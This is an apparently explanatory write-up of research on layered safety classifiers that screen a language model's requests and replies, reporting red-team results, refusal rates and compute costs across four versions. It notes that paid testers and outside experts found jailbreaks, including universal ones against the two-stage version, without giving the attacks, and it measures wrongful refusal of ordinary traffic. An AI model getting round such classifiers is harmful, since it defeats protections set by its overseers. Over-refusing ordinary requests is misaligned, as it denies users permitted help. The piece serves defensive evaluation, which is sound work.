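They responded by replacing the separate classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request. This took more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a simple linear classifier that uses the model's internal calculations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

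For each version, paid testers looked for a method that would get answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The researchers call such a method a high-risk vulnerability.

| Version | Attempts | Vulnerabilities found | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
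| Request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first report. The new design probably isn't the main reason for the drop, because the table shows that their own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%. The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by more than 96%.

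The improvement in security is harder to establish because the testers found only 14 vulnerabilities in the earlier design and the final version combined. If the two were equally secure and every attempt had the same chance of success, the final version would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. Comparing the earlier design with all three newer versions together gives stronger evidence, because a result at least this favourable to the newer versions would occur less than 5% of the time if all four were equally secure. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, although a tester usually makes many attempts to develop a single attack.

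Rates per attempt also depend on who is attacking. No paid tester found a method that got past the two-stage version on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The rates in the table therefore apply only to attackers with about the same skill, time and tools as the paid testers.
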